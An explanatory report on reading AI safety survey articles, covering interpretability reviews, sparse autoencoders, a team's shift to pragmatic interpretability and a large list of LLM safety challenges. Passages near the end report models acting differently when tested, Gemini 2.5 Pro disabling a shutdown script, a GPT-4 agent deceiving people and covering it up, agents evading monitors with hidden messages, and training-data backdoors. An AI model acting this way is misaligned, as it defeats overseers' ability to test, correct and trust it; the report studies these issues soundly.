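# Survey and review articles as a guide to AI safety research

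## What survey articles are and why newcomers to AI safety rely on them

A survey article, or review article, is a paper that summarises and organises existing research instead of reporting new results. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It is young, and its surveys serve many of the purposes that textbooks serve in older subjects. A physicist or a lawyer who moves into the field often begins with a review of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), a paper that lists open problems, or a long report by many authors on the difficulties of alignment, which loosely means getting AI systems to do what people want.

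Survey articles differ in how far a reader can trust them. Some go out of date within months, and keeping them current requires funding. All of them reflect their authors' views. To judge a survey, a reader needs to know what kind of review it is, when its literature search ended, which parts go out of date, and how to check its claims against later work.

### Why newcomers start with a survey

Searching the AI safety literature directly, without surveys, works badly for newcomers because the literature is not collected in one place. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026), by the founders of a new peer-reviewed journal, describes the problem. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Machine learning conferences publish some strong alignment work, but they favour short-term gains in capability and rush their reviewers. Workshops filter weakly for quality.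 Preprints (papers posted publicly before or without peer review), laboratory reports and online forums are fast, but only the most popular items get deep expert scrutiny. The founders are arguing for their own journal, so some of this criticism serves to promote it. However, people who have tried to count the papers have also found them scattered.

An ordinary index search can miss some of the most cited work in AI safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the output of five AI companies and six American universities. They started from OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, but found that it omits papers that companies publish on their own websites and contained none from Anthropic. They therefore collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' sites. By their count, each of these two companies had far more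 citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) similarly added papers from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual authors to its collection of AI safety papers.

Older work can be even harder to find. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the history of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They report that until mid-2023, its researchers shared most of their findings on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. They rarely posted on arXiv, the server where most machine learning preprints appear. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing at all because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Researchers in natural language processing, the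 branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been doing similar work since about 2016 and publishing it at their own conferences. Many of them did not know the forum community existed, and later complained publicly that it was reinventing their tools. Since specialists overlooked so much related work, a newcomer relying on a search engine will probably miss even more.

Searching also requires agreed keywords, and the field has few. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three meanings of "AI alignment". Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers and users want. Under social judiciousness, a deployed system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems more capable than people, which might pursue goals of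 their own and resist correction. These meanings can conflict. Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts is alignment work in the sense of task reliability, but a researcher worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer.

Other central terms are no steadier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack or the consequences of AI for national security, and that "control" can mean steering AI systems in general or one particular set of guardrails. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of "mechanistic interpretability" itself:

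- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- whatever a particular community of researchers produces;
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

The choice of definition determines which papers belong to the subject. For example, one well-known finding is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue a repeated pattern, so that after "ABABA" it predicts "B". This finding meets the causal definition but not the stricter version some researchers prefer, which requires a complete causal account from input to output.

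A survey saves newcomers from having to gather the papers and settle on a vocabulary themselves, but they also take on its framing, including what counts as the field, how to divide it and which questions come first. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out earlier work from natural language processing. Readers who know only these guides have no way to notice the gap. There is also no neutral way to draw the boundary of AI safety research. *AI Alignment* (2023), one of the field's broadest surveys, describes alignment research as held together by "a shared goal, as opposed to a shared methodology", and people who disagree about the goal will draw the boundary in different places.

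### Kinds of review

Nearly all AI safety surveys are narrative reviews, whose writers use their own judgement to choose and interpret the literature. *AI Alignment*, for example, groups the field's aims under robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, and divides its methods into "forward alignment" (training systems to be aligned) and "backward alignment" (gathering evidence that they are aligned, and governing them).

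A systematic review answers one question using every study that turns up in a stated search and meets stated inclusion rules. A typical question might be whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure in adults over 60, and the review would include every trial that met its criteria.

An open-problems paper is a review written mainly to list unsolved questions for others to work on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is one example, with contributors from companies, universities and non-profit groups.

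A living review is one that its authors commit to keep updating after publication, as some medical researchers did with reviews of COVID-19 evidence.

These kinds overlap. An open-problems paper is normally also a narrative review, and a living review can be narrative or systematic. The difference between narrative and systematic reviews matters most to a reader deciding how much to believe, and medical writers have argued over it for years. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article* defines a narrative review as an expert's subjective overview of selected literature, with no prespecified or documented rules for the selection. *A guide to evaluating systematic reviews for the busy clinicians* notes that unless such a review is completely transparent, the reader cannot tell whether it includes all the relevant evidence.

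*Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* rejects the idea that narrative reviews are careless or ad hoc, and describes their purpose as interpretation, critique and the development of theory. *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* adds that the form remains useful where good evidence is sparse or where a subject does not fit into one narrow question. Both conditions hold in much of AI safety. Nobody can run a systematic review of "how to align a system more capable than its makers", because there is no body of comparable trials to pool. The narrative form therefore suits the subject, but the objection about omitted evidence still stands, because even a long reference list does not show what a review left out or why.

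At least one journal expects surveys to do more than cover the literature completely. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel and Scope* lists "surveys without deep synthesis" among the submissions its editors will decline without review, and welcomes synthesis that advances understanding.

### The four dates of a survey

A bibliography gives a survey one year. A careful reader wants four dates.

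A survey's literature cut-off is the date after which it takes in no new work. A systematic review states the date of its search in the methods section. Narrative surveys often give no date, so the reader has to estimate it. Sorting the references by date and finding the month after which they thin out works better than taking the date of the newest one, since authors add a few late references while revising. Some papers give their dates in the abstract, as Strauss and colleagues do in reporting that their data run from January 2020 to March 2025, though their paper is a study of publications rather than a survey.

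A paper's first posting is the day its text became public, usually as a preprint. On arXiv, this is the date of version 1 in the paper's submission history.

The last revision is the date of the newest version in the same history. Readers normally download this version, even when a citation gives the year of the first. A recent revision can mislead, because it may only correct errors or satisfy a reviewer. To find out whether the authors read more papers, a reader has to compare the reference lists of the two versions.

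The journal publication date appears on the journal's own page, often next to the submission and acceptance dates. Papers in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal that has published several AI safety surveys, show the month of publication at the top of the first page. Journal publication usually comes last, although arXiv's 2025 rule on computer science surveys can mean that a paper is accepted before it is posted there.

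The dates can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that four researchers write a survey of methods for detecting deception in language models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | The authors stop searching for new papers |
| June 2025 | They post the preprint and send it to a journal |
| November 2025 | They post a revision with corrected figures and five references that the reviewers asked for |
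| Start of April 2026 | The journal publishes the article |

The article's picture of the field is already a year old when the journal publishes it, and it will be cited as 2026. Suppose a second team stopped reading papers in September 2025, posted its survey that November and never sent it to a journal. That survey is cited as 2025, yet it covers six more months of research. Anyone who chooses the survey with the later year therefore gets the older picture of the field.

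Real gaps can be wider than this. The preprint of *AI Alignment* dates from October 2023, about two years before the journal version. The journal version may include work newer than the preprint, but its date alone doesn't show whether it does.

### What goes out of date

The parts of a survey age differently. *Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (Fok, Siu and Weld, 2025) distinguishes three layers that can go out of date and uses them to classify the updates that survey authors make.

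The evidence layer holds the facts and examples. If a survey reports that the best available detector catches 60 per cent of deceptive answers on some test, a single new paper can make that figure out of date. Such errors do limited harm, because a reader can look up the current figure.

A survey's structure is the set of categories it sorts papers into, and those categories can shift over time. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe one such shift. Chris Olah, who coined "mechanistic interpretability", meant the term to set his work apart from saliency methods, which use gradients to show which parts of an input most affect the output. By 2024, researchers who called their own work mechanistic had taken up gradient-based methods again. A survey that followed the term's original purpose and placed such methods outside the mechanistic branch would now misdirect readers. They would have trouble noticing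 the error, since the survey's description of each paper could still be accurate.

Interpretation is the authors' judgement of what matters. For example, a survey may recommend a problem to newcomers because almost nobody works on it. Two years later, forty groups may be working on it, or the field may have concluded that the problem rested on a mistake. Either way, the advice is now bad. Newcomers are most likely to act on this layer when choosing a project, and it is also the hardest to check, because a judgement about importance can't be refuted by a single figure or paper.

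### Checking a survey's claims

One way to test how well a survey has aged is to compare some of its statements with later work and mark each as holding, overtaken or unsettled. A statement holds if later work agrees with it, is overtaken if later work has contradicted it or gone beyond it, and is unsettled if later findings conflict or do not address the question.

The choice of statements to check can bias the judgment of a survey. Someone who already believes that a survey is obsolete can easily find three obsolete sentences in a hundred pages, and an admirer can find three that have lasted. The remedy is to fix the rule for choosing statements before looking at any later work. The rule might be to check every statement in the abstract that new research could contradict, or the opening claim of each main section. Every statement that fits the rule stays in, including the dull and inconvenient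 ones.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives alignment researchers a stricter model for this. It sets out a preregistered protocol, meaning the method is fixed before the results are in, for measuring how often alignment papers show certain weaknesses. The protocol calls for a random sample of at least 30 papers across four sub-areas, five yes-or-no markers to look for, and double coding, in which two people assess each paper and report how far they agree.

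The claim checks in later sections borrow only the rule fixed in advance. They cover a handful of statements from each survey, too few to estimate how quickly surveys go out of date, and no second coder has checked them. The marks are this report's own judgment, and a specialist might well change some of them. A statement marked "overtaken" may have been correct at the literature cut-off and false two years later, so the mark is not a criticism of the survey's authors. The statement can still mislead someone who reads it today.

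## Two reviews of mechanistic interpretability, and the change of direction that followed

Two large reviews of mechanistic interpretability appeared in April 2024 and January 2025. In December 2025, one of the field's best-known teams gave up the goal that the earlier review had used to define the field. Both reviews still explain the methods well, but only the later one also gives newcomers a sound idea of what the methods are for.

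### A first map of the field

Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* as the first comprehensive review of the subject. Until then, the easiest introductions were blog posts and reading lists. The review starts by comparing the mechanistic approach with three others. Behavioural methods compare a model's inputs with its outputs without examining its internals. Attributional methods, which include saliency methods, trace an output back to parts of the input. Concept-based methods search a model's internal activity for something the researcher already has in mind, such as honesty. Mechanistic work starts from the smallest parts and tries to build up an account of the whole computation, potentially one as explicit as pseudocode. Bereska and Gavves think it is set apart mainly by this ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely, together with a strong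 motivation in AI safety.

Most of their core concepts concern the units in which a network stores information. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Researchers therefore can't label each neuron with a single concept.

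The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The review defines a feature as a unit of representation that does not split into simpler independent parts. Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Features that share the space this way interfere with each other, but the interference is tolerable if each feature is rarely present.

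A toy model shows the effect. It compresses a vector *x* of features, each with an importance *aᵢ*, into a shorter vector *h = Wx*. It then approximates *x* as *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the sum of *aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²* over all features and inputs. With five features and two dimensions, the model represents more of the features as they become rarer.

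The linear representation hypothesis is the separate claim that features are directions, and the review gives evidence for and against it. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello could at first read the board from its activations only with a nonlinear decoder, but a linear one worked when its labels were "my pieces" and "your pieces" instead of black and white. Against the hypothesis, one study found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which no single direction can capture.

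Features and the weights that connect them form circuits, and the induction head is the standard example. How far mechanistic interpretability can scale depends partly on whether different networks learn the same circuits. Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong hypothesis, that the same features and circuits appear in all networks trained on similar tasks, from a weak one, that networks find analogous solutions but implement them differently. The evidence they collect supports only the weak hypothesis, so researchers may have to redo much of the work for each new model.

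Their chapter on methods divides them into observation and intervention. The simplest observational tool is a probe, a small classifier used to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Testing that requires intervention, usually by activation patching. Suppose a model completes one prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome" and another about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The researcher saves the activations from the Colosseum run, then repeats the Eiffel Tower run and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information about the location.

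Sparse autoencoders are an observational method, and they get the most hopeful treatment in the chapter. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x*, expands it into a much longer vector *h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)*, and rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of learned directions, *x′ = Σ hᵢfᵢ*. Training minimises *|x − x′|² + α|h|₁*. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in *h*, which encourages reconstructions that use only a few directions for each input. If superposition is real, those directions should be the features. The review reports that the directions score better than neurons on automated tests of interpretability, that the method scales to state-of-the-art models, and that it can find features relevant to safety.

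The safety case is the least settled part of the review. Bereska and Gavves list ways a deeper understanding of networks could be used, including to screen for deception, erase dangerous knowledge and give early warning of new abilities. Nearly all of these uses are hypothetical, and many of the citations are to forum posts rather than experiments. The review also describes possible harms. Insights into networks have already inspired more efficient designs, and the editing tools that remove private data could also be used for censorship. Bereska and Gavves concede that the field may help little with slow, systemic dangers, such as economic structures that stop serving people, and that how useful the field seems to readers will depend on which risks they already think likely.

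### A list of what does not work yet

Sharkey and colleagues reviewed the same field in January 2025 but organised their review around unsolved problems. Their definition of the goal is looser and doesn't require pseudocode. On their account, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

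Sharkey and colleagues sort the open problems into three groups. Problems of method concern how to take networks apart, describe the parts and check the descriptions. Problems of application concern uses such as monitoring a deployed system, controlling it more precisely, predicting what it will do in new situations and extracting scientific knowledge from it. For example, researchers drew unfamiliar chess concepts out of the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Socio-technical problems concern policy and the field's own standards. One of these has already appeared in lobbying, where the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box nature of AI models, a claim they call false.

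Two of the problems of method matter most for what happened next.

One problem is how to divide a network into parts. Reverse engineering a network, like reverse engineering an engine, involves taking it apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. According to the review, the field has not yet managed to take networks apart properly. Neurons are polysemantic, and so are attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some representations also seem to spread over several layers. Superposition requires a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions, which older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do. Sparse autoencoders can, and they became the leading method for that reason.

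One objection to sparse autoencoders is that they reconstruct a model's activations poorly. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. In the much smaller GPT-2, reconstructions reduced performance by 10 per cent when the autoencoder had trained on data from the task at hand and by 40 per cent when it had trained on the full range of text. A larger dictionary of features reduces the error, but in the extreme case every data point has its own feature and the dictionary explains nothing. Researchers can also predict much of the error from the original activations with a linear formula, which suggests that the method systematically misses something.

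The training objective causes another difficulty. It rewards sparsity because researchers assume that sparse features are easier to understand, but this stops being true when training pushes too hard for sparsity. As a dictionary grows, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A specific feature may also take over cases that belonged to a general one, leaving odd gaps in it. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats did. This dependence is awkward for a method meant to find a network's basic units. The most fundamental objection is that autoencoders describe activations, the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, but don't explain the mechanisms themselves.

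The other problem is knowing whether an explanation is true. A researcher typically collects the inputs that most strongly activate some component, notices a pattern and writes a label. In a study of BERT, an early language model, people who did this gave the same direction in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. People can find plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

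They describe a range of tests, some much harder to pass than others. An explanation should predict how the component responds to new inputs. It should also predict surprising failures well enough for someone to construct an input that triggers one. One team tested its explanation of a curve detector in an image model by replacing the detector's parts with handmade substitutes. Others compile a known program into a network's weights, so that they can check an explanation against the right answer. The hardest test is to use the explanation for an engineering task and compare the result fairly with methods that need no understanding of the network, without cherry-picking the tasks. Few studies had tried this, and interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in those that did.

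Circuits had trouble with easier tests. One study found that a circuit could match the whole model's average performance on a task and still poorly predict the model's behavior on individual inputs. Researchers had also chosen their tasks because they were simple to study, which makes the method look easier to apply than it is.

The review relaxes the standard in one place, arguing that an interpretability method need not always beat competing methods, because one that performs about as well may improve faster with further work. That may be right, but a loose reading of it would excuse almost any disappointing result.

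### Who stands behind the second review

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, assembled the review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that paid for the work and gave feedback at several stages. Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo, managed the project, did much of the writing and reconciled the contributors' views where they differed. The second author, also at Apollo, contributed substantially to the framing and drew all the figures. The other authors helped write the first versions of various sections and commented on drafts. According to a notice beneath the abstract, the views in the paper do not necessarily reflect those of any individual author or institution.

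The title page lists 29 authors under 18 affiliations. Six are at Apollo, three each at Anthropic and MIT, and two each at Google DeepMind and Northeastern University. The other 13 affiliations have one author each. Grouped roughly by type, nine authors work at universities, seven at companies and 13 at non-profit or independent research groups.

Because its authors come from 18 organisations, the review is unlikely to reflect one company's view. That range may also explain why so much self-criticism remained after editing, since Stephen Casper, one of the MIT authors, had been making similar criticisms for years. But the authors' views may not differ much. Nearly all of them do interpretability research, and a group chosen that way is unlikely to conclude that the subject deserves less attention. Two people from one organisation also did most of the framing.

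Because of the notice, readers cannot cite a sentence from the review as the position of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or tell from the text which authors disagreed with it. Bereska and Gavves, by contrast, are both responsible for every sentence in their review.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to the review's hardest test, a fair comparison on a useful task. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how well they traded reconstruction error against sparsity. It later concluded that six months of this had taught it little about whether the method worked. Lower error is better, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what a given error meant for practical tasks.

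Tests on useful tasks gave clearer results. In one experiment, the team compared an ordinary probe, which reads all of a model's activations, with a sparse probe, which reads only a few of the features found by an autoencoder. Using so few features lets a person see what the sparse probe relies on. The team predicted that it would also be more robust and so cope better with data unlike its training data, but it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Sharkey and colleagues had already reported that interpretability methods that modify activations were not competitive at unlearning.

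Anthropic made a further comparison when it audited a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which many people had expected to supply cleaner directions, did not beat this simple method. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because the subtracted direction might contain other concepts that induce bad behaviour by themselves, though the DeepMind team thought this unlikely.

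After these results, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. It complained that the field was investing more in them than the results justified, though it did not call them useless.

Some evidence favors autoencoders, mostly as tools for discovery. Researchers used them to find internal signals in language models for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. The search did not involve refusals or admissions of ignorance, yet the signals affected whether a model said it did not know. In another experiment, one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and autoencoders helped others, who had not been told the goal, to find it. The searchers also had a data set containing some plainly suspicious training documents, so part of the work resembled a clever text search. Cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to autoencoders, have revealed models planning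 ahead. In one study of detecting personal information, classifiers using autoencoder features did better than ordinary probes, though not on the English-only data.

These results conflict less than they seem to. An autoencoder helps when nobody knows what to look for, but it adds little when researchers already know, because they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe. Bereska and Gavves described a larger hope, presenting autoencoders as a way to recover a network's true features and so as a step towards a complete account of it. Neither group of results gives that hope much support.

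### December 2025: a team changes its goal

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and his colleague Arthur Conmy are among the open-problems review's 29 authors. In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It said it would instead choose problems whose solutions would help advanced AI go well, and use whatever methods solved them.

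The team gave two kinds of reasons. The first was that AI systems had changed. Safety researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they noticed a test, but before 2025 they had seen only minor examples. Now they could study this and similar behaviour in real systems instead of toy ones. The second was interpretability's record. The useful results had all come from partial understanding, and complete understanding seemed about as far off as before. The team thought that networks contain some understandable structure that explains the broad outlines of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers had made progress on understanding the structure but very little on the rules of thumb.

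The new procedure is meant to stop researchers from fooling themselves. They start with a real goal, such as catching a scheming model, and turn it into a proxy task they can measure on today's models. Success on the proxy task should make a sceptic more confident about the real goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including plain prompting and reading a model's written reasoning. They may explore out of curiosity, but after a limited time, typically about two weeks, the findings have to prove useful for some task.

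One of the team's cases shows why it tries simple methods first. In an experimental setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found confusion over which instruction took priority. When they added a line giving priority to the shutdown, the model always complied. They did not examine the network's internals. The team says that work like this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that the label does not matter.

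Six other co-authors of the review, including Casper and two Anthropic researchers, commented on drafts of the announcement. This doesn't mean they endorsed it, but it suggests that the change of direction came out of the same conversations as the review.

The announcement drew public criticism from opposite directions. One critic objected to asking in advance how a piece of research will help, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said what their theories would change and that a rule requiring results within ten years would have excluded their work. He saw the announcement as another sign that AI safety researchers now aim only at small improvements and no longer at understanding intelligence, though he later said that he mainly meant other parts of the field. Others replied that small improvements account for most progress in the world and that many people think they can reduce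 the risk from AI substantially.

The team agreed that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. The team's members disagreed about how much, but the team thought researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it.

A long-standing sceptic of interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, but said the outcome had been foreseeable for years. The sceptic had deliberately left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems, and he blamed its long dominance partly on a culture of deference to the field's most admired figures.

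The third disagreement is about how to work, and it weakens the announcement's main example. Jack Lindsey, another co-author of the review, led the team at Anthropic that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. His group usually follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on, and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. The audit is therefore good evidence that looking inside a model can solve a real problem, but weaker evidence for the DeepMind procedure, because his team works differently.

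These disputes rest on two questions that evidence might eventually settle. The first is whether anyone could fully explain a large network in the time available. The second is how closely the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. The DeepMind team expects them to be fairly similar and to arrive fairly soon, but grants that someone who expects very different systems has more reason to prefer basic science. A newcomer choosing a research project has to take some view on both questions, even if only implicitly.

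Later surveys have recorded the change. The 2025 edition of a yearly volunteer review of AI safety has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as the first two of six research orientations. The other four cover how models learn, what caused their behaviours, whether models can interpret themselves, and how to automate the research. They also ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, a question that Bereska and Gavves mostly answered by describing possibilities.

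Barez and colleagues also start the history of the field much earlier, with work on neural networks from the 1960s and 1980s. This fills the gap that Saphra and Wiegreffe found in popular guides, and Saphra is a co-author of the newer survey. Two of its senior advisers, Mor Geva and Stella Biderman, had co-written the open-problems review, so the survey is not a fully independent check on that review.

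### Six statements checked

Both reviews have passages on sparse autoencoders, detecting deception or other dangerous thinking inside a model, and the field's own shortcomings. The claim check uses the first sentence in each passage that marks a claim as true for the time being, with wording such as "current", "remains" or "thus far".

| Review | Statement, in paraphrase | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | Judging the quality of a sparse autoencoder remains hard, because nobody knows the true features | Holds |
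| Bereska and Gavves | Evidence that current models develop deception by themselves is lacking, apart from flattery and some theory | Overtaken |
| Bereska and Gavves | Current research often uses single techniques instead of combining them | Unsettled |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Sparse dictionary learning, the family that includes sparse autoencoders, is currently the most popular unsupervised way to decompose a network | Holds |
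| Sharkey and colleagues | Evaluators currently rely on tests of outward behaviour | Holds |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Interpretability has thus far produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice | Unsettled |

The statement about judging autoencoders matches the DeepMind team's later complaint that it could not interpret its own error measure. Barez and colleagues still list evaluation among the open problems.

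The review's claim about deception rests on a source from 2023. Newer evidence was available by January 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues cited several studies of models that deceive users, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests later added to it. The review has been revised to include papers from after April 2024, among them newer research on autoencoders, but the revision left this claim unchanged.

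The leading teams now routinely use several methods on one problem. The DeepMind team still sees a strong bias towards elaborate methods among its colleagues, though no one has counted how often researchers favour them.

The events of 2025 could most easily have outdated the claim that sparse dictionary learning was popular, but it remained true. Barez and colleagues focus their long chapter on feature extraction largely on autoencoders and related methods. The chapter also has a section on these methods' failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random seed.

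Safety work also still relies on outward behaviour, since Barez and colleagues treat behaviour-based safety measures as standard. The Anthropic audit is an important exception because the behavioural test had failed there.

The last statement is hard to judge because "few" is not a specific number. Steering played a part in a real pre-release audit, and companies can use probes to catch misuse, but a strict reader would still call these uses few.

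So five of the six statements are either still true or open, and the only one plainly out of date belongs to the evidence layer. But the rule tends to pick statements from that layer, since authors attach words like "currently" to facts much more often than to judgements of what matters. It misses Bereska and Gavves's statement that scaling sparse autoencoders to the most advanced models is critical, and their definition of the field as an attempt at complete reverse engineering, because neither contains a word that warns the reader it may go out of date. In 2025 one of the teams best placed to do the scaling decided that it was not worth the effort, and by the end of that year the team had also given up on complete reverse engineering.

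The interpretation therefore went out of date first. The structure has lasted much better, and Barez and colleagues still compare behavioural, concept-based, attributional and mechanistic methods under much the same headings as the 2024 review. The judgements of Sharkey and colleagues have also lasted better, partly because their looser definition of understanding allows for the DeepMind team's new approach. The dates of their review could still mislead a reader, because *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September 2025, eight months after it was first posted and three months before two of its authors announced that they had changed direction.

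## A many-author list of challenges: "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models"

The two interpretability reviews cover one branch of AI safety research. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tried to cover the whole field for large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and run most of today's chatbots. They posted the paper on 15 April 2024 and revised it on 6 September, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that month. It lists 18 challenges in three categories, with 214 research questions.

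Five of the six questions checked below are still open in 2026, and the paper's categories have worked fairly well for reasoning models and agents. Its weak points are its deliberate omission of some subjects and the difficulty of knowing which of its 42 authors is responsible for a given sentence.

### How 42 people divided the work

The author list shows only roughly who did what. Usman Anwar of the University of Cambridge comes first. Symbols mark 14 people as major contributors and 16 as advisers, including the last author, David Krueger, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. The other 11 have no mark, but the project's website, which lists only 38 authors, credits eight of them with a minor contribution.

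The authors' fields include machine learning, language processing, AI safety, AI ethics, economics and law, and nearly all of them work at universities. None lists an affiliation with a company that builds leading models. Anwar and colleagues present this as an advantage, saying that the research agendas such companies publish mostly promote their own approaches.

The four people missing from the website appear to have joined later, and at least one, Aleksandar Petrov, seems to have added his own research topic. The journal version includes a question, absent from the website, about whether a suitable prompt could make a fixed model imitate almost any function. If so, no amount of training could fully stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions with prompts. The main result behind the question comes from Petrov.

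### What a question list gives a reader

Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers looking for a topic, and they meant each question to be about the size of a dissertation. This gives newcomers more help in deciding what to do next than a summary of findings would. Each challenge comes with its own background, so people can read them in any order. The tradeoff is completeness, since the authors state that they do not try to survey any area comprehensively.

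A question can also preserve a doubt that a summary would probably drop. In one experiment, an agent that improved with experience performed far worse when researchers replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Anwar and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 learned better from feedback or was more capable from the start. The difference matters for safety, because an agent that keeps learning may acquire dangerous abilities after its makers have tested it.

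The drawback is that the questions have no ranking. A newcomer can't tell which of the 214 the authors consider most urgent.

| Category | Challenges | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding of LLMs | 7 | 68 |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | 63 |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | 83 |

"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" describes its main focus as technical and 13 of its 18 challenges as fully technical. Yet its sociotechnical category, on how AI and society affect each other, has the most questions, including 34 on governance alone. The paper will therefore seem more technical from its headings than from its lists of questions.

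### One challenge from each category

One challenge in the category of scientific understanding concerns agents, language models that act instead of only answering. Developers make them by giving a model tools, memory or special instructions, so that it can, for example, run the code it has written. Anwar and colleagues warn that instructions in ordinary language leave things out, especially what the agent should not touch, and that agents in tests filled the gaps with unwarranted assumptions. They add that pursuing a goal can encourage bad behaviour. An agent built on GPT-4 deceived people when this made its task easier, continued after researchers told it that the behaviour was illegal, and tried to cover it up.

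Monitoring may not catch such behaviour. People can only check work that they understand, and an agent that learns how its monitor works may learn to evade it. Agents could also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. In theory, if the messages were hidden perfectly, a monitor without the cryptographic key could never detect them. The six questions for this challenge cover how agents learn over time, how to make them cautious when instructions are vague, how to measure deception and power-seeking, how to build monitors, how to test them, and how to judge the safety of each tool.

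One challenge listed under development and deployment methods is data poisoning. An attacker plants text in a model's training data so that a trigger, such as a particular phrase, later produces the behaviour the attacker wants. This hidden weakness is called a backdoor. Researchers had shown that an attacker could poison large image models for only 60 dollars by editing public web content. Nobody had shown the same for a language model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from internet text. The main obstacle was cost. "Foundational Challenges" estimates that training even the smallest Llama 2 model once would cost about 300,000 dollars.

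Among the later stages of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, was harder to poison than instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. But a successful attack on the feedback stage could unlock every kind of harmful behaviour at once. Studies disagreed about whether larger models resist poisoning better. Standard safety training usually did little to remove backdoors. The six questions run from how to study pretraining attacks with limited resources to how to find and remove backdoors.

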